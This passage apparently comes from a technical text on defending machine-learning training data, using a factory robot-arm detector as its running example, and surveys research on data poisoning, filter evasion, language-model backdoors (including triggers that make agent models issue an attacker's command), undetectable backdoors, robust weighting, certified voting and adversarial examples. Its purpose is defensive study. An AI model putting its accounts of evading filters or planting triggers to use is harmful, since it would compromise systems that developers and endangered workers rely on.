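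The calculation depends on the assumptions that the training set is large enough for the loss on new data to be close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter to the result. Crouching workers are too rare to affect the average loss much, but they are very important for safety. A limit on average loss also does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves the average almost unchanged.

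How well filtering works depends heavily on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class. They could then guarantee that a model telling handwritten 1s from 7s would have an error of at most 7% even with 30% planted data, and their own attacks produced an error of no more than 4%. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a model sorts into positive and negative, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% planted data. The reviews have many more features than the digits, most of them irrelevant, which makes attacks easier.

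### How attackers got past the filters

In practice, the developer has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain planted examples, so the attacker can influence the filter as well as the model. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres this way, an attacker with 30% planted data could raise the error on the handwritten digits to 40%, compared with at most 7% when the filter used the true centres. With up to 5% planted data, they could still guarantee that the damage would be small.

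Planting more examples lets an attacker place them further from the clean data without this filter removing them, because they shift the average it uses. Suppose 1,000 clean examples have an average of zero, and the filter removes anything more than 3 units from the average of all the examples. If an attacker plants 300 examples at position x, the average moves to 300x/1,300, or about 0.23x. The planted examples pass as long as x − 0.23x is at most 3, so x can be as large as 3.9. With 30 planted examples, x can be no larger than 3.09.

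Other filters are easier to evade with a few examples. A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated examples, so it can miss a handful of planted examples that resemble one another. A training-loss filter relies on a model that has learned from the planted examples and may fit them well.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to exploit weaknesses in data filters and tested them against five filters based on these measures: two versions of distance from the class centre, nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition. Despite the filters, 3% planted data raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, an e-mail dataset for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any single example can change the model, sometimes increased the damage because the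 model could no longer fit the few planted examples separately from the rest.

These 2018 results describe a near-worst case for simple models. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, and no human looked at the data. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so filtering still stops an attacker who has not planned for it.

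Researchers later found similar weaknesses with neural networks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which spectral signatures flagged 135 pictures when only 100 were planted. For most pairs of classes, the method flagged none of the planted pictures, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) reports that an outlier filter was only slightly better than guessing. Of the 500 pictures it removed, 248 were planted, compared with an expected 200 for a random choice. This is weaker evidence against the filter than it seems, because the expected 200 implies that 40% of the pictures inspected were planted, although planted pictures made up only 4% of the whole training set. A filter that looks for unusual pictures can hardly work when so many of the pictures it inspects are planted.

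Many planted examples may also be irrelevant to the attack. Yang and colleagues examined 500 planted pictures and found that about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when they trained a network from scratch, compared with about 90% when they retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The pictures that mattered did not have the highest loss, so a filter based on loss mostly removed clean pictures.

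Early in training from scratch, however, those pictures began to push the network's internal values in different directions from other pictures. Yang and colleagues repeatedly dropped pictures that were isolated in this way, which stopped several of the leading attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy. Their method assumes that the attacker can alter each picture only slightly.

### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

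Language models train on more documents from the public web than anyone could read. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models trained on more text did not require more planted documents to poison. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable values). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not.

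Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage. The team found the same pattern when they further trained existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

Such a small number of planted documents is very hard to find. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contains about 260 million documents. A filter that caught every planted document but also flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag about 2.6 million, and only about one in 10,000 of those would be planted.

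An imperfect filter would still make the attack harder. If it removed 60% of the planted documents, an attacker who planted 250 would have 100 left, which was too few in these experiments. The attacker would have to plant 625 to have 250 left, assuming that those 250 worked as well as the original 250.

Later training can weaken a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on only clean text. The model gradually switched less often, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the planted examples into the training data.

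Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours in models with no more than 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

In October 2026, a team with some of the same members reported that text planted only in the first stage of training can still make a model issue an attacker's command after later training on clean data (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). The later training taught each model to operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of characters,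 even the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general capability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Even tests with the right trigger would have revealed little if run after the first stage of training, because the behaviour emerged only once the model had learned to follow instructions.

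This does not mean that 250 documents would be enough for such a behaviour. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, planted text made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, about 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents. They also tried one token in 200,000, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents. The attack on the largest model still worked occasionally, but they trained only one model for each setting at the lower rates.

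A poisoned model can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. Such a model may give a harmful answer to anyone who asks about an affected subject. The researchers propose checking answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This check works on the model's output, so it does not depend on finding the planted text. An independent laser scanner beside the robot arm could provide a similar check.

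### Whether planted data can always stay hidden

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures, which remained fairly realistic and correctly labelled. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". Some triggers arise without an attacker, as when adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a network trained on ordinary ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

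The same could happen in the factory. If a yellow pallet truck appears in hundreds of training frames and none of them contains a person, the network may learn that the truck means an empty area and miss a worker standing beside it. The risk to the worker is the same whether or not an attacker arranged this.

Their argument shows that every detection method has to assume something and fails when that assumption is wrong. It does not show that detection is hopeless. The same is true of models that vote, a defence covered in the next section, which cannot use features that appear in only a few examples.

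Khaddaj and colleagues chose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how strongly, on average, a model favours the given label on examples with a feature after training on k others that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Khaddaj and colleagues' method removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. But they give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more picture of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it. The method might flag pictures of crouching workers for the same reason.

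In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result about a different attacker, who trains the model for the customer. This attacker can use digital signatures, which computers use to verify who sent a message, to add a backdoor to any classifier. A customer who can only try inputs and see the answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

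For certain simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who can inspect the entire model and its training data. The attacker trains on the agreed data and follows the agreed algorithm, but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, as much of modern cryptography does.

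This is a serious problem for a factory that buys a finished network, but screening the data does little to address it, because in these constructions the data can be entirely clean. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted through the data alone would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. That was optimistic, because spectral signatures had already failed to detect hidden triggers in 2019.

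*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a better reason to think there are limits to what planted data can do. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the planted examples. If training on m examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, then a defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can train a model the same way, and it will recognise the trigger about as well. A trigger too hard for the defender's model to learn would also be too hard for the poisoned model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

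The defender needs full access to the model, knowledge of the training procedure and a set of inputs already marked as containing the trigger or not. A factory that has never suspected that a sticker could be a trigger will not have such a set. Kaneko states that the result applies to identifying the trigger, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes attacks in which the planted inputs, as well as their labels, carry information about the trigger. For a factory, it would be most useful after an incident, when investigators have examples and want to find every input that could cause another incident.

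### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers increasingly train one model on the output of another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can transmit traits that are not visible in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

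A filter that checks examples one at a time would not flag a list of numbers. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common way to save computing time by training only a small add-on to the student, but not when they trained all of the student's parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede each conversation. In one experiment, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when these instructions matched those used in training, but only to 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

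An attacker probably could not rely on such a channel. But Nief and colleagues worked with models whose values are public, while Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's commercial models, whose training outsiders cannot inspect. Developers who use one model to generate data for another should at least record which model they used, since they will not be able to tell from the data.

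### Controlling and repairing the data

Defenders can also make it harder to plant examples. A factory can keep provenance records of which camera took each frame and when, who labelled it and who later changed it. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, shows whether anyone has altered the frame since. Alber and colleagues point to similar calls for better records in medicine.

Provenance records help most once someone suspects planted examples. Suppose 40 labellers each handled 2,500 of the factory's 100,000 frames, and one of them planted 250. Once investigators have traced a few bad frames to that person, they can recheck the person's other frames. The careful check in the KITTI study took 78 seconds per box. At that rate, 2,500 frames with one box each would take about 54 hours, compared with 2,160 hours for the whole set. Relabelling would still miss planted frames with correct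 labels, so the factory might prefer to discard all 2,500 if other labellers' frames cover the same poses.

A factory can easily restrict who adds or changes the frames it records itself, though this does not stop an authorised insider. Restricting access is much harder for data from the web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set for language models. A factory that starts from a network trained on public pictures is also exposed to any planted examples in those pictures.

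A small trusted subset, collected from people and equipment the developer controls, gives the filters a reference that outsiders cannot easily influence. The gap between 7% and 40% on the handwritten digits suggests how much such a reference could help, although a real trusted subset would give only an estimate of the true class centres. The subset would also need to include crouching workers, or the filters might treat every crouching worker in the main collection as suspicious.

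If the network has already learned from planted data, the most reliable repair is to find and delete those examples and retrain from scratch, as Tran and colleagues did. Further training on clean data does not require finding the examples, but its results are mixed. It gradually weakened the language switch, but in the models that operate a computer, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that their signature-based backdoors survive such training.

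They suggest two other remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. A supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training correctly, using random numbers it could not manipulate, although the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The user could also add random noise to each input to mask the trigger, but would need to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Noise strong enough to hide a trigger such as a sticker on a sleeve might also hide the worker's hand.

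## Weighting training examples

A filter that runs before training either keeps an example or removes it. Developers can also keep every example and change how much each one counts during training. Ordinary training counts all n examples equally and minimises their average loss, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i:

average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i

One bad value can change a mean a lot. Suppose a depth camera measures the distance to a motionless worker ten times and gives nine readings of 2 m and one of 20 m. The mean is 3.8 m. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 2 m. If the bad reading were 200 m, the mean would be 21.8 m and the median would still be 2 m.

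The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data whose corruption can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, this is 1/n, or one value out of n. For the median, it is about half. Corrupting four of ten readings to 20 m leaves the median at 2 m, and corrupting a fifth moves it to 11 m.

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, often uses a model from the statistician Peter Huber. Each training example comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution P̃ that can be anything at all:

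P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses a harsher version, in which an attacker looks at the clean examples, then replaces a share ε of them. With ε = 1%, the attacker could replace all 1,000 frames of crouching workers in the factory's 100,000.

### Making suspect examples count less

The trimmed loss ignores the share ε of examples that the network currently fits worst:

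trimmed loss = average of the (1 − ε)n smallest losses

The developer has to guess ε. The losses change after each training step, so an example that looked wrong early on can count again later, whereas a filter would have deleted it permanently. Shen and Sanghavi proved in 2019 that a related procedure finds the right model for a few simple problems, according to *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021).

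Another approach is to change the loss function. Cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label, has no upper limit. If p is 0.0001, the loss on that one example is 9.2, and training will adjust the network a great deal to reduce it. A noise-tolerant loss has an upper limit. The simplest is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

Suppose there are two possible labels and a share η of them are wrong at random. If the network gives the true label a probability of p, its expected loss is

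(1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp = η + (1 − 2η)(1 − p)

If η is below a half, this is smallest at p = 1, as it would be with perfect labels. Random errors shrink the differences between good and bad answers but do not change which answer is best.

By the same formula, the method fails on systematic errors. If labellers overlook 60% of crouching workers, then η = 0.6 for those pictures and the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0. The network therefore learns to predict an empty area with certainty. With cross-entropy, the predicted probability of a worker would still be 0.4, and the factory could protect the worker by slowing the arm whenever that probability exceeded 0.2.

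A loss of 1 − p also makes difficult pictures slow to learn, because the network barely adjusts to an example it gets badly wrong. A common compromise is (1 − p^q)/q, which is close to cross-entropy when q is near 0 and equals 1 − p when q is 1.

Co-teaching, a 2018 method, trains two networks. From each small batch of pictures, each network selects those on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. The method relies on the tendency of networks to learn common patterns first and memorise odd labels later, so that early in training a low loss usually means a correct label. A network that selected its own training pictures would keep accepting any wrong label it had once accepted, whereas the other network, which started from different random values, may leave that picture out.

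Both networks would probably find crouching workers difficult, though, and would then leave them out. Yang and colleagues found that deliberately planted examples can have low loss.

### Making badly served groups count more

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, moves weight towards the examples that the network handles badly. It considers a whole set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet in use, and minimises the average loss under the worst of them:

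min over models θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q ℓ(θ) ]

Here E_Q means the average over examples from Q. If 𝒬 is very wide, the network spends its effort on conditions that will never occur. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divided the training data into known groups and let 𝒬 contain only mixtures of those groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so no mixture can be worse than the worst group. With n_g examples in group g, the objective becomes

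worst-group loss = max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ_i, summing over the examples in g

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most of the waterbirds are on water, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in the contradictions, so a network can learn to rely on those words.

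| Dataset | Smallest group | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

The group DRO figures come from networks that Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. When they trained to the end on CelebA, group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. A large network can fit every training picture, including all 1,387 blond men, which brings its loss close to zero in every group. The worst-group objective then has nothing left to improve, although the network has memorised the rare pictures without learning to recognise new ones. Early stopping or a strong penalty on large internal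 values prevents this perfect fit.

Sagawa and colleagues also compare group DRO with ordinary training stopped equally early, which makes the gain on Waterbirds look much larger, from 6.7% to 86.0%. This overstates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made ordinary training perform much worse on the rare group. The table instead compares group DRO with ordinary training run to the end.

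Small groups still generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. In the factory, the added term would be about ten times as large for the 1,000 crouching frames as for the other 99,000.

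Weighting cannot help a group that has no examples. If none of the frames with the yellow pallet truck contains a worker, the group "worker beside a pallet truck" is empty and adds nothing to the training loss.

These results are from 2019 and come from old networks, but developers have kept using the idea. Li and colleagues list applications of DRO in training, fine-tuning and aligning language models.

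When the data has no group labels, a developer can minimise the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, CVaR is an upper bound on the worst group's average loss, because no group of that size can have a higher average loss than the highest-loss examples.

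### Errors and rare cases can have the same loss

Trimming and DRO weight the same examples in opposite ways. Suppose detector A has a loss of 0.10 on 95% of the pictures and 1.00 on the other 5%, while detector B is slightly worse on the 95% and much better on the 5%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 95% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Loss on the 5% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Average loss | 0.145 | 0.1575 |
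| Loss after trimming the worst 5% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Worst-group loss | 1.00 | 0.30 |

For detector A, trimming discards the whole 5%, giving a trimmed loss of 0.10, while the worst-group loss is 1.00. Detector A has the lower average and trimmed losses, but B has the lower worst-group loss.

If the 5% are pictures of crouching workers, B is the better choice for the factory. If they are mislabelled pictures, A is better, because B's low loss on them means it has learned the errors. The table does not show which is the case.

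Huber's formula has the same ambiguity. It can describe a training set with 5% crouching workers equally well as all clean (ε = 0) or as a mixture in which P is everyone else, P̃ is the crouching workers and ε = 5%. Choosing between these descriptions requires an assumption about what clean data look like. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that DRO without such an assumption typically pushes outlying points even further out, which increases their influence. DRO does resist outliers if 𝒬 contains only distributions that satisfy the assumption.

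The median, by contrast, can hide a correct reading that differs from the rest. If nine depth readings show the floor at 2 m and the tenth shows a hand at 0.5 m, the median is 2 m, which leaves out the hand.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated DRO's weakness on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether a person will reoffend. With 5,049 training records, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated widely during training. They then did five rounds of training an ordinary network and removing the 200 records with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 records, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this smaller set, DRO became much worse, while ordinary training was barely affected.

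The removal alone is weak evidence that errors were to blame, since high-loss records may be difficult but correct. *Contextures* (2025) also raises this objection. The flipped labels are much better evidence because they are certainly errors.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, combines the two approaches. It drops the share ε of examples with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. With 1,000 frames, ε = 1% and α = 10%, DORO would drop the 10 frames with the highest loss and train the network on the next 99.

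| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 16 groups | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments), 16 groups | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CelebA, CVaR cut average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. This loss was much larger than the one group DRO caused with known groups, although the two experiments divided the data differently.

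DORO also depends on a good guess for ε. In one series of tests on CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.5% and fell at higher values. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so a slightly larger trim could remove all of it. Although DORO trains without group labels, Zhai and colleagues used them to decide which version of each network to keep. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

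Li and colleagues advanced the theory in 2025 by treating bad training data and later changes in conditions as separate problems. Inside the DRO calculation, they replace a sum over the training examples with a robust estimate of what that sum would be on clean data. With no bad examples, the problem reduces to ordinary DRO, and with no change in conditions, it reduces to ordinary robust learning. Many earlier attempts to combine the two did not achieve this.

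The error provably grows no faster than √ε, where ε is the share of bad data, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves the bound on the error. The proof covers generalised linear models, which add up weighted features and apply a simple function to the sum, and it assumes that the clean data do not spread too widely in any direction. It does not cover a neural network that finds people in pictures.

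### Information that separates the two

A developer who cannot tell errors from rare cases by their loss needs other information, such as group labels. Trimming the 3% of the factory's 100,000 frames with the highest loss removes 3,000 frames, which could include all 1,000 that show crouching workers. If the developer uses pose labels to trim 3% within each pose instead, only 30 of those 1,000 frames are lost.

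*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that group DRO may severely overfit to label noise when one group has far more of it than the others. Group DRO also needs group labels. A labeller who overlooks a crouching worker will not record that the worker was crouching, so these labels have to come from someone else or from a second sensor.

A developer can also use a trusted subset to check suspicious frames. Suppose a supervisor stages 200 frames with the arm switched off and records who stood or crouched where. The developer can then test whether giving a suspicious frame more weight raises or lowers the loss on the trusted frames. A correctly labelled frame of a crouching worker should lower the loss, while one labelled "empty" should raise it. *Quality over Quantity* used reference recordings for robot arms for much the same purpose.

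Repeated labelling costs more but needs no staging. If three people label each frame and each overlooks 10% of workers at random, a majority vote misses only 2.8% of workers. But each labeller overlooks crouching workers 60% of the time, so at least two of the three will miss a crouching worker in 64.8% of cases, and a majority vote is less accurate than a single labeller.

The labellers' disagreement is more useful than their majority vote, because at least one of the three sees the crouching worker in 78.4% of cases. The factory could therefore send every frame with a split vote to a careful reviewer. If each labeller marks a worker in 3.5% of empty frames, the reviewer would also have to check about 10% of the empty frames. These figures assume that the labellers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if a shelf hides the worker from all of them.

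### Voting among separately trained models

Reweighting training examples may reduce the harm from bad ones, but for a neural network it does not establish how many bad examples can be present without changing a particular output. A certificate does, because it is a mathematical guarantee that the output cannot change under a stated amount of corruption.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k parts and train a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. They train each model with the examples in a fixed order and with fixed random numbers, so the same data always produce the same model. The models then vote on each new image.

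A planted example ends up in a single part and can change at most one vote. At worst, it takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The number of planted examples that the result is certain to survive is therefore

⌊(votes for winner − votes for runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up.

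Suppose 250 models classify a shape beside the robot arm, with 160 votes for "worker", 70 for "trolley" and 20 for "empty". An attacker who plants 45 examples could switch 45 votes from "worker" to "trolley", which would tie them at 115. The result therefore withstands 45 planted examples if ties go to "worker" and 44 if they do not. Altering an existing frame counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts of the training data, so the result withstands 22 altered frames.

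The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided the trigger works only because of planted training examples. The examples do not have to be independent of one another, which helps when they are successive frames from one camera. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this to extend the method to networks of linked items. The method requires that no other item can affect which part an item goes into.

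But the certificate holds only up to 45 planted examples, and an attacker inside the factory could easily plant more. The labeller in the earlier example planted 250 frames. Even if all 250 models voted the same way, the certificate would cover only 125 planted frames, so the factory would need at least 500 models to protect against that labeller.

Training more models leaves less data for each, and Levine and Feizi measured how much accuracy drops as a result. The last column below gives the median certificate, which is the number of planted or deleted pictures at which half of all test pictures still get an answer that is both correct and guaranteed.

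| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The network that Tran and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 classified 92% to 93% of pictures correctly. With 250 models, each trains on only about 20 pictures per class, and their vote is correct for only 55.7% of pictures. The median certificate is 5, down from 9 with 50 models, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the winning class's lead.

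Splitting the data among models does the most harm on rare cases. If the factory's 1,000 crouching frames are divided among 250 models, each model gets four. Most of the models might then output "empty" when a worker crouches, and the certificate would guarantee that a few planted frames could not change this wrong output.

Much less accuracy is lost if only the labels are in doubt. All the models can then share features learned from all the pictures without using labels, and the developer divides only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models together classified 89.0% of pictures correctly, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. This method would suit a factory that records its own frames and sends them to an outside contractor for labelling.

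*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate somewhat by reusing each example in several models, in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven conjecture about the limits of any defence. It argues that, if the conjecture is right, voting of this kind comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, but only if the models use the training method that needs the fewest examples.

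### Newer certificates

Levine and Feizi assume that one planted example or changed label is enough to change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find which votes an attacker could change to alter the ensemble's prediction with the fewest changed labels.

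Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties favour the winner. An attacker has to change four votes, so the older certificate covers three changed labels. If each model's vote changes only after 20 of its labels have changed, the attacker must change 80 labels, and the certificate covers 79.

On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation had a median certificate of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote of models trained on its parts. On CIFAR-10, the single model gave some correct and guaranteed answers even with 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. Splitting the data makes a guarantee easy to prove, but the resulting guarantees seem to have understated how robust the undivided model already was.

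These results apply only to changed labels, and the main calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a proof that the error shrinks as a real network's layers get wider, but the calculation is still an approximation for a detector of ordinary size.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. The copies then voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the total, to make the system issue a different valid call.

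The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so a third of the calls were wrong regardless of how strong their certificates were. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same model, so documents planted in that model's original training text could affect every vote. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were planted in original training text.

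Running the 500 copies one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster but cut accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack, which manipulated 10% of the data used to teach a model people's preferences and aimed to make the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. A vote of 20 models reduced the attack's success compared with a single model in all 24 settings tested. In the setting where the attack on the single model worked best, the vote cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

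No certificate covers that result, because a vote of 20 models cannot guarantee protection against more than 10 planted examples. Part of the improvement may come from each model seeing a twentieth as many planted examples, since Souly and colleagues found that whether an attack works depends largely on the number of planted examples.

Delay would be the first obstacle for the robot arm. The joint-position network took up to 305 milliseconds to react. At that speed, 250 copies running one after another would take 76 seconds, in which a worker could walk 122 metres. The factory would have to buy enough processors to run the copies in parallel, or use only ten models and accept a certificate that covers at most five planted frames.

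## Training on disturbed inputs and varied conditions

Weighting and voting limit the damage from bad training examples, but a detector trained on perfect data can still fail if someone deliberately alters its input images, or if the light, the camera or the workers' clothes change. Developers prepare a network for such changes by training it on altered inputs. They can search for the small changes that most increase the network's error, add random noise, or vary the conditions as they would vary in a real factory.

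### How a tiny change misleads a network

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a normal one but produces a different output from the network. In Wen and AbouRizk's simulation, one such input led the network to classify a helmet as a "pencil sharpener".

During training, the computer works out how the loss would change if each of the network's internal values changed slightly. The same calculation can show how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. These rates of change are called the gradient. An attacker who wants a higher loss only needs the sign of each rate, which shows whether to make that colour value brighter or darker. The gradient-sign step moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

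x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The changes are tiny, but there are many of them and they all push the same way. Take a simplified detector that multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a worker. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker moves each value by 4/255, or about 1.6% of the range from black to full brightness. Together, the changes lower the score by

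150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 2.36

If a detector was 90% sure that a worker was present, the calculated disturbance lowers its score from 2.20 to −0.16, which is a probability of 46%. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.006. This helps explain why ordinary sensor noise rarely shifts the score as much as a calculated disturbance of the same size can.

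Real networks are nonlinear, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved too far.

Whether a change is small depends on the measure. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues list three common measures in *A.I. Robustness* (2024). L0 counts the values that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original picture and the changed one, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A sticker on a sleeve changes a few values by a lot, so it is small by L0 and large by L∞.

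### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training looks for the network values θ that give the lowest loss when every training picture has been altered in the worst permitted way:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over changes δ within ε of ℓ(θ, x_i + δ, y_i) ]

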